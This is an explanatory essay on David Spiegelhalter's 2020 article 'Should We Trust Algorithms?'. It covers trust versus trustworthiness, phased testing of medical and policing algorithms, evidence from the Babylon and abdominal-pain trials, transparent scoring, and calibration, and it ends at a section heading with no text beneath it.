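# David Spiegelhalter's "Should We Trust Algorithms?" (2020)

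## What does the article argue, and where does the argument come from?

Hospitals, police forces and courts increasingly use algorithms, meaning computer procedures that turn data about a case into a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published David Spiegelhalter's *Should We Trust Algorithms?* on 31 January 2020, when concern about the ethics of such systems was growing. Spiegelhalter thinks a more basic issue may be whether people should believe an algorithm's output and the claims made about it. He argues that developers should show that an algorithm deserves trust by testing it in four phases, as drug companies test medicines, and disclosing the results in a form that people can use and check.

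David Spiegelhalter is a British statistician who began working on computer-aided diagnosis in the late 1970s. By 2018 he chaired the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at Cambridge University and was president of the Royal Statistical Society. The article develops the argument of *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, an invited talk he gave in December 2018 at NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning. In the talk he drew mainly on medical systems and suggested to the machine-learning researchers that some "fairly basic" statistics might help them. In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy with David Spiegelhalter* (2018), a TWIML podcast interview about the talk, he discussed the difference between being trusted and being trustworthy, which he took from the philosopher Onora O'Neill.

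### Trust and trustworthiness

O'Neill, a specialist on Kant, gave the 2002 Reith Lectures, a yearly BBC radio series, under the title *A Question of Trust*. Trust here means the attitude of a person who relies on someone or something. Trustworthiness means deserving that attitude, and either can exist without the other.

*A Point of View*, an essay on whether trust or trustworthiness comes first, uses the case of the American financier Bernard Madoff to show how long a deception can last. Investors trusted him for years while he took their money. People can also fail to trust someone who deserves it. In *Trustworthy AI*, the philosophers Kelp and Simion (2024) imagine an impeccably trustworthy person whom a prankster has surrounded with misleading evidence of dishonesty. Anyone who saw that evidence ought not to trust the victim, even though the victim deserves trust. O'Neill thinks something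 like this happens to politicians. In a Times Higher Education interview, *Onora O’Neill*, she said that very few of the many politicians she had known were dishonest, and that plenty of people know the misery of being trustworthy without being trusted.

These cases explain why O'Neill rejects "more trust" as a goal. A campaign that raised trust in Madoff would have enlarged the fraud. In *Don't ask for trust in statistics, earn it*, Spiegelhalter recounts her view that people who ask how to improve trust in science or in institutions are asking the wrong question. She argues that organisations should stop trying to manipulate the public into trusting them and instead earn trust by demonstrating that they are trustworthy. Spiegelhalter likes the idea because it puts the responsibility on the authority rather than the audience. He presumes it comes from Kant's ethics of duty, though he admits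 he has never read any Kant.

The word "demonstrate" is important to the argument. The prankster's victim is trustworthy, but this does the victim no good because other people can judge only by evidence. Dishonest people have to pretend to be trustworthy, as *A Point of View* points out, so they will hide or doctor the evidence. A useful demonstration therefore has to be something that outsiders can check and that a fraud would find hard to fake. Performance metrics are a popular choice, but O'Neill is wary of them. She told Times Higher Education that they "create perverse incentives", with universities constantly worrying about their scores. An algorithm's accuracy score is also a performance metric, and a developer who needs a good one has a motive to pick flattering test cases.

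### Claims about an algorithm and claims by it

Spiegelhalter's own contribution is to ask what should be trustworthy. In the talk, he answered that people should expect trustworthy claims both "by the system" and "about the system". Claims by an algorithm are its outputs on particular cases, such as an estimate of one patient's chance of survival. Claims about an algorithm come from its developers or sellers, who say what it can do and how well they have tested it.

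The article opens with HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England used to estimate the risk that a person would reoffend and has since retired. HART used a random forest, a machine-learning method that grows many decision trees from random samples of past cases and combines their predictions. Spiegelhalter notes that critics strongly contest the reliability and fairness of such tools, and he cites a civil-liberties warning about predictive policing algorithms: "their use puts our rights at risk." The patient-safety website pslhub reprints this opening passage in *Should we trust algorithms*.

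Claims about a tool that predicts reoffending, such as a police force's statement that it is accurate or fair to different groups, need to be checked separately from claims by the tool, such as a "high risk" label on one arrested man. Some invented figures show why. Suppose police apply the tool to 1,000 people, 100 of whom will reoffend. It flags 80 of those 100, and also 180 of the 900 who will not reoffend. It is then right about 800 people (the 80 it correctly flagged and the 720 it correctly left alone), so the force can truthfully report 80% accuracy. Yet only 80 of the 260 people flagged, or 31%, will reoffend. An officer who hears "80% accurate" and reads a flag as "this man will reoffend" will be wrong more than two times in three. The accuracy figure is also less impressive than it sounds, since a rule that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate.

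The civil-liberties warning fits less neatly into this scheme. Part of it concerns facts, since the police have no good reason to use a tool on anyone if it cannot predict reoffending. But a person might object to being held in custody because of what similar people did in the past, even if the claims made for the tool were honest and its predictions were excellent. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) pick out custody, sentencing and parole as the decisions where handing judgement to algorithms most evidently affects individual rights. Spiegelhalter's issue comes before the ethical one, because nobody can weigh an intrusion against its benefits without knowing whether there are any. Once the facts are settled, people still have to decide whether the benefits justify the intrusion.

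In the 2018 talk, Spiegelhalter offered a set of headings that anyone confronted with an algorithm can turn into questions:

- Who is responsible for it?
- Can other people understand it well enough to check it?
- How accurate is it, and how large are its errors and uncertainties?
- Can someone explain it in non-technical terms to the people it affects?
- Is it fair to different groups?
- What benefits and harms does it bring in actual use?

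Spiegelhalter set the last of his six questions apart, as one that a list of good principles can easily omit. An algorithm could have a named owner, an open design and a high score, and still change nothing for the patients or suspects it assesses. He also had questions about individual outputs: what drove this conclusion, what would have changed it, whether the case lies within the algorithm's competence, and how certain the conclusion is. A custody officer could ask the supplier of a tool like HART all of these questions.

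### Can a machine be trustworthy at all?

O'Neill developed her distinction for people and institutions, and many philosophers think it applies only to them. They usually argue that trust can be betrayed, and Hanhart and Zohar (2026) write in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* that a colleague who lets us down has betrayed us, whereas a bridge that gives way has only failed. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (posted in 2025 but written earlier) draws on the political theorist Russell Hardin, for whom I can trust someone only if I believe they take my interests into account because they are mine. A diagnostic program has no goodwill or motives, so on this view a doctor can rely on it but cannot trust it. According to the survey of the dispute in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger regards "trustworthy AI" as conceptual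 nonsense and a tool for ethics washing, the use of ethical language as a cover. If he is right, the aim stated in the title of the talk *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* is impossible to achieve.

The objection doesn't affect the half of Spiegelhalter's argument that concerns claims about an algorithm, because people make those claims. A developer can lie, exaggerate or leave out a failed test, and a regulator can hold the developer to account for it, so O'Neill's idea applies directly. Hanhart and Zohar make much the same division in writing about eye doctors who use diagnostic software. They place trust in the developer who chose the training data, the regulator who licensed the device, the hospital that bought it and the people who monitor it, since all of these have commitments and can break them. They think the doctor can only rely on the software's output for an individual patient, not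 trust it, and only as far as the doctor has grounds to. In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) also attribute trustworthiness to a network of relations that includes people, not to the artefact alone.

An episode from Spiegelhalter's own work shows people answering for the output of an algorithm, which cannot itself apologise or feel shame. His team adapted an existing model into a calculator of "heart age", the age of a healthy person with the same risk as the user, and 2.9 million people used it in three days. Nearly all of them got a heart age above their real age. Many were furious, partly because the calculator ignored exercise. Spiegelhalter told the NeurIPS audience that his team was responsible, that the general-practice database behind the model held no data on fitness, and that the team would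 now add exercise.

It is harder to say in what sense an algorithm's claims could be trustworthy, because no person makes them. On one of the slides, Spiegelhalter remarks that the probabilities from a simple model of passengers' survival on the *Titanic* "mean what they say" and are therefore trustworthy. He means that they are calibrated, so among passengers to whom the model gave a 60% chance, about 60% survived. Calibration is a statistical property that anyone with the records can test, and it requires no goodwill. If a critic insisted on reserving "trustworthy" for moral agents, Spiegelhalter could write "well calibrated" instead and lose very little. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* similarly defines moral trust as an appraisal of someone as, for example, a responsible or accountable agent, and denies that we need AI to be trustworthy in that sense.

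Kelp and Simion would still apply the word "trustworthy" to machines. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to live up to one's obligations, and they argue that machines have something close enough to obligations because they have functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it ought to beat, even though it has no will. Likewise, there are facts about how a diagnostic system ought to work. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that, on their account, a function can come from the designer's intentions or from a history of successful performance. Against the argument from betrayal, Kelp and Simion borrow a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A colleague brings spare sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but you have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't, since he never owed you any. On this reading, trust differs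 from reliance because it involves an expectation based on a norm and not merely on a track record, and a machine's function supplies a norm.

The weak point of this account is that a function can be a bad one. Kelp and Simion's critic J. Adam Carter observes that YouTube's recommendation system might perfectly fulfil its function of keeping people watching even as it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that the system would then be trustworthy for that task, and that their account concerns trustworthiness for a particular task. The reply is fair, but it means that calling a system trustworthy conveys little unless the task is named. A tool like HART might be trustworthy for ranking arrested people by their chance of reoffending but a poor guide to which of them should stay in a cell.

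So the objection does not defeat the argument, although parts of it still hold. Hanhart and Zohar's most forceful point is about individual cases. In their example, an automated screening system has cleared the eye photograph of a 58-year-old who has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years. In its main trial, the system detected 87.2% of cases of the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy eyes. But the researchers had included extra people likely to have the disease, and this patient's photograph is near the lower limit of acceptable quality. There is every reason to trust the makers, the regulator and the hospital, but that does not settle whether to rely on this result. A doctor could ask a colleague why the eye looked healthy, but the software gives no reasons for its result, and it will repeat any mistake on similar patients in every clinic that uses it.

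Hanhart and Zohar overstate slightly when they say that population figures entail nothing about the individual. Doctors rightly apply trial results to patients who were never in the trial, and the frequency of an outcome among similar people is often the best evidence available. The difficulty is knowing whether a particular patient really is like the others. Spiegelhalter raises this issue when he asks whether a case lies within the algorithm's competence, but someone at the bedside has to be able to answer that question.

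Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, raises a different objection, which applies even to a highly reliable system. Pritchard separates trust in people from trust in objects and argues that even an object needs more than a good success rate to be trusted. A parachute that opens 99% of the time, but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump, is statistically reliable, yet nobody should trust it. It lacks what Pritchard calls safety, because it could easily have stayed shut even when it opened. This matters to a statistician because a test on stored cases counts successes and does not reveal near misses. The idea needs some adjustment for Spiegelhalter's algorithms, though, since a forecast of a 70% chance of rain can be good even if the day could easily have stayed dry. For an algorithm that gives probabilities, the probability should be stable, and a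 user can examine that by asking how much it would change if one input had been slightly different.

Pritchard's remaining argument concerns generative systems such as chatbots, whose fluent answers encourage people to treat them as persons. A trustworthy informant has to believe what she says. Pupils would feel betrayed if they learned that their excellent biology teacher was secretly a creationist who taught evolution only because the job required it, even though every lesson was accurate. In Pritchard's view, generative AI does not understand its own output and so cannot believe it, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. That premise is open to dispute. Pritchard acknowledges some dissent, and the works cited in its support date from 2019 to 2025, in a field where the systems change every few months. The practical worry remains either way. Unlike HART's outputs, which looked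 machine-made, a paragraph of confident advice looks like testimony, and readers may trust it as they would a person without asking who, if anyone, stands behind it.

Shifting trust from the machine to the people around it creates a problem of its own. The philosopher Fei Song proposes that we should trust a network of people and machines if the people are trustworthy and the machines reliable. Kelp and Simion answer that such a network can still commit systemic injustice, such as racism, even when everyone in it acts with goodwill and every machine works as it should. Suppose, for example, that police have long patrolled one district more heavily than others and so have made more arrests there. A tool that learned from those arrests could predict new ones accurately, and its developers could describe it honestly, but the people of that district would still have a grievance that checking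 the tool's predictions and the developers' claims about it would not reveal.

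## What evidence would show that an algorithm does any good?

Of Spiegelhalter's six questions, the one about benefits and harms in actual use costs the most to answer. Stored records cannot settle it. Someone has to put the algorithm in front of its users and see what changes. Makers of medicines face the same problem and work up to it in stages, and Spiegelhalter wants developers of algorithms to do likewise. In the 2018 talk he set the two sequences side by side:

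| Phase | Drug | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety: first tests on human subjects | Digital testing: performance on stored cases |
| 2 | Proof of concept: estimates of effect and best use in selected subjects | Laboratory testing: comparison with humans, tests with users |
| 3 | Randomised controlled trials against the existing treatment | Field testing: controlled trials of impact |
| 4 | Surveillance after launch for long-term side effects | Routine use: monitoring for problems |

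In a randomised controlled trial, chance determines which people or groups use a treatment or tool and which go without it, so that the two sets should otherwise be alike.

Spiegelhalter cites *Designing Medical Informatics Research and Library—Resource Projects to Increase What Is Learned* (1994) for the scheme. In it, Stead, Haynes and colleagues recommended splitting a complex project into modules and testing each one rigorously. Shortliffe and Davis had already published an eight-stage scheme for testing medical software in 1975. Morley, Morton and colleagues reprint it in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021).

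The rows of the table do not match perfectly. An algorithm's first phase runs on old records and cannot hurt anyone, so it is closer to the test-tube work that comes before a drug trial than to a drug's first phase, which puts volunteers at some risk. An algorithm can therefore get halfway through the sequence, and attract a good deal of publicity, before anyone tries it on a patient.

### Testing on stored cases

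Spiegelhalter illustrates digital testing with a public database of 1,309 passengers on the *Titanic*, 39% of whom survived. He trained a range of algorithms on a random 70% of the passengers and tested them on the other 30%, about 393 people. The test needs separate cases because an algorithm can do well on its training data by fitting quirks that will not recur in new data.

Each algorithm gave every test passenger a probability of survival. Spiegelhalter marked these with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the score for n passengers is

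(1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A 60% forecast of survival adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the sum if the passenger lived and 0.36 if the passenger died. A lower score is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

We can judge an algorithm's score by comparing it with the score from giving every passenger a 39% chance of survival, which uses no information about individuals. Each survivor then adds 0.61² = 0.3721 to the total, and each death adds 0.39² = 0.1521. In the test set 36.1% of passengers survived, slightly fewer than in the whole database, so the average is 0.361 × 0.3721 + 0.639 × 0.1521, or 0.232. An algorithm that doesn't score below 0.232 predicts survival no better than giving everyone the same 39% chance.

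The best Brier score, 0.139, went to a small classification tree, a flow chart of a few questions, such as whether the passenger's title was "Mr" and whether they travelled third class. It gives every "Mr" a 16% chance of surviving. An average of several neural networks scored 0.142 and a single neural network 0.146. A much larger tree, which had fitted the quirks of its training data, scored 0.150. The two trees were equally accurate, both putting 80.6% of passengers on the right side of 50%. Their Brier scores differ because the Brier score also penalises misplaced confidence.

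But the small tree leads the averaged networks by only 0.003, on fewer than 400 passengers. Spiegelhalter used the bootstrap, a resampling method, to find out how much of that lead could be luck. He drew a new sample of the same size from the test set, putting each passenger back after drawing, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. He ranked the algorithms on the new sample and repeated the procedure thousands of times. The small tree came first in 63% of the samples, a neural network in 23% and a random forest in 8%. The tree would have come first in a league table, but the evidence leaves more than a one-in-three chance that some other algorithm is really better. The 63% applies only to these trained algorithms. To compare the methods used to build them, he would also have had to resample the training data and rebuild each algorithm every time.

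Stored cases also come from a particular time and place. Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning and AI research for Patient Benefit*, point out that a score on historical data is a guarantee only if the process that generated the data stays the same across years and hospitals, which it often does not. In an NHS-funded review, *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) pooled 32 accuracy studies. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that a tool flags a sick person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. The ratio was about eight times as high when researchers tested a tool where it had been developed as when they tested it at an independent centre. It was three times as high when the developers did the testing as when others did. Both estimates are rough, but they justify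 some suspicion of any score that a developer reports from its own data.

### Testing in the laboratory

Laboratory testing compares the algorithm with human experts, ideally using judges who do not know which answers came from the machine. Spiegelhalter likens this to the Turing test. Such testing can reveal as much about the experts as about the algorithm. In a 1970s evaluation of Mycin, an early program that advised on treating infections, judges found more than 30% of both the computer's and the clinicians' decisions unacceptable.

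His recent example is Babylon, a British company that sold online consultations and had built a chatbot to suggest diagnoses and advise patients how urgently to seek help. In *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, most of them Babylon employees, tested the system on 100 written cases. General practitioners played the patients, and seven other doctors each interviewed the patients in between 47 and 78 of the cases. The system's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 80.0% of cases, against an average of 83.9% for the doctors. A slightly smaller share of the diagnoses it listed were wrong, and an independent judge rated its advice on urgency safe in 97.0% of cases, against 93.1% for the doctors.

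Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, found several problems with this comparison. Every case involved a condition that the system already covered. Some of the doctors playing patients worked for Babylon and might have known how best to give the system information. And one participant, Doctor B, did much worse than the other six. Without Doctor B, the doctors' average for including the right diagnosis rises to 87.3%, and they also move slightly ahead of the system on the other two measures of diagnosis. Babylon replied that Doctor B was a registered doctor who saw real patients. That is a fair answer, since real patients are sometimes treated by weaker doctors. But if removing one doctor can reverse the result, the comparison is too small to support a conclusion either way.

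Razzaki and colleagues also reported no statistical tests. The 97.0% safety figure means three unsafe recommendations in 100 cases. By a standard calculation, that result is compatible with a true unsafe rate from about 1% to 8%, a range that includes the doctors' 6.9%.

Coiera took the criticism to *The Lancet* in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018), which commended Babylon for publishing a fairly detailed description of its system. According to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018), the three nevertheless saw no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and thought it might do significantly worse. Babylon's chief scientist replied that the study was meant only as a pilot and that the company had said larger studies must follow. Babylon's paper supports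 his account, but the company's publicity had made the bolder claim that the system was "on-par with human doctors". Spiegelhalter wants outsiders to be able to check claims of this sort about algorithms.

In a later comparison reported by MedCity News, general practitioners put the right diagnosis among their top three suggestions 82% of the time, while Babylon's app did so 32% of the time. The best app, at 70.5%, belonged to Ada Health, which had paid for the study. Babylon's app thus did much worse in a study funded by a competitor than in the company's own test, as the review of abdominal-pain tools would lead one to expect. Babylon collapsed in 2023, though that doesn't show whether its app was accurate. *Online healthcare company Babylon places two units into administration* (Davies, 2023) reports that administrators took over its UK holding company and its AI division, while an American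 firm bought the clinical business, which served 100,000 NHS patients.

Even a large contest with a neutral organiser would leave out parts of real care, because simulated patients cannot forget a symptom, refuse a test or go home early, and nobody's treatment depends on the answers.

### Trials in the field

If a field trial randomly decides for each patient whether the doctor may consult the algorithm, the doctor may apply what they learn from it to patients who are supposed to be treated without it. Statisticians call this contamination. One remedy is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole teams or individual doctors instead of patients. Another is a stepped-wedge design, in which every site eventually gets the algorithm, but in a random order.

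Spiegelhalter's main example is a cluster-randomised trial of a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, which Wellwood and colleagues reported in 1992. Over 29 months, 40 junior doctors in a British accident and emergency department saw 5,193 patients. Chance put each doctor in one of four groups:

- One group worked as usual.
- One filled in a structured form for each patient, which required an initial diagnosis.
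- One filled in the form and also received the computer's diagnosis.
- One had the form, the computer and monthly meetings that gave feedback on performance.

The program used naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from each symptom as though the symptoms were unrelated, and only 64% of its diagnoses were correct. Its diagnoses of appendicitis were right less than half the time, while its diagnoses of "non-specific" pain, meaning pain with no identifiable cause that needs treatment, were right 82% of the time. Doctors found the program clumsy. They used it in only half of eligible cases and had its result before making their diagnosis in only 39%. It very rarely corrected a doctor's wrong initial diagnosis. Yet among patients with non-specific pain, admissions and surgery fell by more than 45%.

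Spiegelhalter's explanation is that the forms and the computer changed the department's culture by encouraging junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis. The doctors then recognised non-specific pain more often and sent those patients home instead of keeping them on a surgical ward, which made an operation unlikely.

Comparing the four groups helps separate the computer's effect from that of the forms and feedback. Liu and colleagues reanalysed the results for all patients, whatever their diagnosis. Doctors working as usual admitted 42.8%, those with forms 38.2%, those with forms and the computer 38.5%, and those who also had feedback 34.2%. So adding the computer to the forms made no visible difference to admissions. The improvement came with the forms and, apparently, the feedback meetings. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, had already suspected this from earlier studies and advised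 researchers to work on forms and feedback instead. Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer program.

Their figures also put the 45% in context, since admissions across all patients fell by a fifth at most. The surgical benefit is less certain than the drop in admissions, because the groups did not differ significantly in negative laparotomies (operations that find nothing requiring surgery). Sending more people home did not lead to more burst appendices. There were 46 in the whole trial, and they were proportionately more common among the patients of unaided doctors, though that difference could be due to chance.

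If the hospital had installed the whole package and simply compared admissions before and after, it would probably have credited the computer with the improvement. Comparisons without randomisation can also go wrong in less obvious ways. In a Stockholm study that Liu and colleagues rejected, the rate of negative operations was 15.5% with a scoring system, against 29.2% in eight outside studies. But the outside studies counted only patients who had had surgery, while the Stockholm figure covered everyone with suspected appendicitis, including many who did not have surgery.

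Researchers tested the idea of "heart age" in a randomised trial of more than 3,000 people, who received either their heart age, their Framingham score (a conventional estimate of cardiovascular risk), or neither. After 12 months, risk scores had fallen most in the heart-age group and least in the control group. The trial did not measure heart attacks, so it does not establish that anyone lived longer. But it suggests that heart age can prompt people to look after themselves, which a survey of user satisfaction would not have shown, because the heart age calculator infuriated many people. A maths professor told Spiegelhalter that it was "just a load of random numbers", and a BBC producer was annoyed to hear of raised risk factors despite having none.

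Such trials used to be very rare. Liu and colleagues found 32 studies of accuracy but only one randomised trial, Wellwood's, of the effects of an abdominal-pain tool. Twelve years later Vollmer and colleagues could think of "few examples, if any" of health algorithms that had conclusively improved patients' outcomes. The number of trials has since grown quickly, according to a 2024 review by Han and colleagues, which El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues discuss in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026).

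### Monitoring in routine use

A successful trial shows that an algorithm helped where and when it was tested. Afterwards, the patients change, hospitals buy new scanners and medical knowledge advances. For the fourth phase, Spiegelhalter relies on Ted Shortliffe, a pioneer of computerised medical advice. Shortliffe asks those responsible for a system to keep its knowledge up to date, look for near misses as well as failures, and design it to fail safely.

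There is still little research on how to do this. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of how medical AI performs after development. They screened 628 records and found 18 eligible studies, only a few of which followed a system in live use. The review covered peer-reviewed publications, so hospitals may be doing more than it shows. One of the 18 studies looked at hospitals' own practices and found large differences between hospitals.

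Monitoring an algorithm also takes more than tracking a single score. One study in the review showed that a system's probabilities can become inaccurate while its ability to rank patients by risk hardly changes, so a team that tracks only the ranking would miss the fault. Another described a problem that arises when an algorithm works. Suppose a system warns that certain patients are likely to die, and staff respond by treating and saving them. The hospital's records will then make those warnings look like false alarms. If an engineer retrained the system on those records, it would learn to rate such patients as low risk and stop giving the warnings that had saved them. Drug surveillance has no exact counterpart to this problem, because drugs are not retrained on patient records.

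### How well does the comparison with drugs hold?

Morley and colleagues give three reasons that trials designed for drugs are poorly suited to AI. The software may change after the trial. Its effects depend on how people interact with it, which makes results harder to reproduce. And many clinical problems have no gold standard, an agreed right answer to check a diagnosis against.

The lack of a gold standard is less of a problem in the field than in the laboratory, because a trial can count admissions, operations and burst appendices even if doctors never agree on whether a diagnosis was correct. An algorithm's effects also depend on its users, which seems a reason to hold field trials. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which people read brain scans with help from a language model. The readers' diagnoses improved on average and they worked faster, but the model also led them to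 change some decisions wrongly. A test of the model alone could not have revealed either effect. Drug researchers give some patients a placebo to separate the effect of the chemical from the effect of taking a pill. Nobody can make a placebo computer program, but in the abdominal-pain trial the group given only forms served much the same purpose.

Updates are a more serious difficulty. A pill made today is the same as the one in last year's trial, but developers might replace a program several times in the 29 months that Wellwood's team needed. Nobody could run a new field trial for every version. A developer could rerun the tests on stored cases each time, at little cost, and repeat the trial only when an update changes what users see or do. Someone must still judge which updates matter, and the developer has an interest in deciding that few do.

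The comparison with drug trials is weakest for general-purpose systems. A drug trial tests a fixed dose for a named disease, and a regulator licenses the drug for that use. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, but they know they are going beyond the evidence. A chatbot may draft letters and also advise someone about chest pain, and no list of its uses would be complete. Researchers can still run a trial of one use, such as reading brain scans, and a hospital can act on the result. But developers cannot run trials in advance for uses that nobody planned, so evaluating those uses depends mostly on monitoring, the phase with the least research behind it.

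## What should an algorithm explain, and how should it state its uncertainty?

Test results can persuade outsiders only if outsiders can find them and make sense of them. A developer could answer a demand for transparency by publishing the code, the data and a thousand pages of results, and leave almost everybody as ignorant as before. O'Neill therefore thinks that disclosure is not enough, and Spiegelhalter adopts her four tests of whether it does any good:

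- Accessible: the people concerned can get at the information.
- Intelligible: they can understand it.
- Usable: it helps with the decision they face.
- Assessable: they, or someone acting for them, can check it.

In the article Spiegelhalter calls this "intelligent transparency"; in the talk he used O'Neill's phrase, "intelligent openness".

One of his slides shows a decision tree for the *Titanic* data that passes the first test and fails the second. The slide shows the whole algorithm, but about half of the tree's many questions are about the fare, with cut-offs as close together as 7.7 and 7.8, and it gives one small group of passengers a 100% chance of survival. Readers could trace a passenger through this tree but couldn't say in a sentence why it gives the answers it does. The small tree that had the best Brier score needs at most three questions per passenger and is quick to understand.

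### Explaining the algorithm and explaining the case

A regulator mostly needs a global explanation, which describes how an algorithm works in general: what data it learned from, whether the people in those data resemble the people it will assess, which inputs usually matter most, and how it performed in tests. A patient mostly needs a local explanation, which describes why the algorithm reached a particular conclusion.

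Engineers need additional methods to get a local explanation from an opaque algorithm. One method, LIME, fits a simple model to the algorithm's behaviour around a single case. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes a flu-predicting algorithm for which LIME identifies the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. Another method looks for a counterfactual, a change in the inputs that would have changed the result.

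Spiegelhalter's slides include a counterfactual that took a lot of manual work to find. Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge narrowly missed the top rating of three stars under a very complex scoring scheme, and its chief executive blamed delayed discharges and cancelled operations. But the hospital would also have earned the third star if four more junior doctors had complied with rules on working hours. Of its 417 junior doctors, 391 complied, which is 93.8%. With 395, the figure would have been 94.7%, which rounds to 95% and earns a point, and after several layers of scoring that point would have raised the final rating to three stars. The chief executive may also have been right, since fewer cancelled operations might have been enough too. A result can have several true counterfactual explanations, and whoever publishes one can choose the most convenient. Because explanations can confuse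 or mislead, Spiegelhalter wants researchers to test them when evaluating an algorithm's impact.

His example of how to serve several audiences at once is Predict, an online tool for doctors and patients to use after breast cancer surgery. It estimates a woman's chance of survival for up to 15 years and how much further treatment might improve it. In 2018 it had about 30,000 users a month. It offers five levels of explanation:

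1. A gist in words.
2. Graphs and numbers in several forms, which change at once when the user alters an input.
3. Text and tables about the methods.
4. The mathematics, a Cox model (a standard regression method for survival times) that allows for deaths from other causes.
5. The code.

Few patients will read the code, but they still benefit from its publication because a statistician who finds a mistake can report it. A newer version of Predict launched in spring 2024. It uses more recent data and accounts for the harms of treatment as well as its benefits. Hsiao, Wishart and colleagues (2024) tested the new model on American patients in *Validation of the PREDICT Breast Version 3.0 Prognostic Tool*.

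### A score that explains itself

Some algorithms need no separate explanation. GLADYS, a program that interviewed patients about stomach and bowel pain by computer, gave points for and against each diagnosis. Spiegelhalter shows its reasoning about whether one patient had a peptic ulcer:

| Evidence for an ulcer | Points | Evidence against | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vomits, then eats within three hours | 5 | History of less than a year | −8 |
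| Food relieves the pain | 4 | No waterbrash (sudden flow of saliva) | −3 |
| Family history of ulcer | 4 | No seasonal pattern | −1 |
| Smoker | 4 | | |
| Pain wakes the patient at night | 3 | | |
| Pain in the upper abdomen | 3 | | |
| Pain comes in episodes | 2 | | |
| Patient can point to the site | 2 | | |
| Abdominal pain | 1 | | |
| Total | 28 | Total | −12 |

The patient starts with −8 points, because only 30% of such patients have an ulcer. Adding 28 and subtracting 12 gives a final score of 8, which GLADYS converts to a 68% probability.

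The points work because they are logarithms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. By Bayes's theorem, each new finding multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how much more common the finding is among people with an ulcer than among people without one. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a doctor can add up points instead of multiplying factors. The figures on the slide fit this scale:

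score = 10 × ln(odds)

Odds of 0.43 give a starting score of −8.47, and adding 16 points brings it to 7.53 (the slide rounds these scores to −8 and 8). The odds are then e^0.753, or 2.12, and the probability is 2.12/3.12, or 68%. Each point multiplies the odds by about 1.1, so the four points for relief by food multiply them by about 1.5.

The table is both the calculation and the explanation, and a doctor can use it to see what would have changed the answer. If nobody had asked about family history, the patient would have four points fewer and a 59% chance of an ulcer. The doctor can also challenge the starting score. In a clinic where only 10% of such patients have ulcers, the same answers would give a probability of about 35%.

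Simply adding up the points treats the findings as separate pieces of evidence. If two of them usually occur together, the total can count the same fact twice and come out too extreme, unless the developers adjust the points. Spiegelhalter mentions the claim, which he associates with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that developers needn't sacrifice performance to get a model people can interpret, but he asks in which contexts this is true. It held for the *Titanic*, where the small tree did best. It is less plausible for medical scans, since points for individual pixels would mean nothing to a doctor. For eye scans, Google DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital instead tried to show the intermediate steps between the image and the recommendation.

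### Probabilities that mean what they say

Even with a clear explanation, the 68% is useful only if GLADYS is calibrated, meaning that about 68 of every 100 patients who get that figure turn out to have an ulcer.

Suppose instead that an algorithm gives 100 patients a 90% chance of an ulcer and only 70 of them have one. The algorithm is overconfident, and the Brier score can reveal this. If 90% were right, the average score would be about 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. It is actually 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Spiegelhalter published a test in 1986 that compares an algorithm's actual score with the score expected if its probabilities are right. On the *Titanic* data, the random forest was very overconfident, as was a method that predicts from the most similar past cases.

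A single unlikely outcome does not show that a probability was wrong. The small tree gives every "Mr" a 16% chance of survival, so about one such man in six should survive. Karl Dahl, a 45-year-old joiner travelling alone in third class, survived by diving into the freezing water and climbing into Lifeboat 15 while people on board tried to push him back. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because an algorithm that gave everyone the average chance would be calibrated but would give no information about any individual case.

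Calibration can also worsen over time. *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model* reports that the older version 2.2 of Predict substantially overestimated the number of deaths, although it ranked patients by risk almost as well as its successor. Women who used version 2.2 therefore saw survival chances that were too low on average, however well the graphs explained them.

Even a well-calibrated algorithm may be used on a patient unlike any in its training data, and most algorithms will still return a number. Someone with a broken rib, for example, could answer GLADYS's questions and receive an ulcer score. Detecting such cases requires a further check, such as measuring how far the patient's data lie from the training data, or how much several versions of the algorithm disagree. If the check flags a case, the algorithm should withhold its answer and refer the case to a person. *Trustworthy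 medical AI systems need to know when they don't know* (2021) cites studies in which physicians, especially novices, relied too much on algorithms they could not evaluate and made mistakes by following them. No such check can catch every case, because a patient may be unusual in a way that nobody recorded.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

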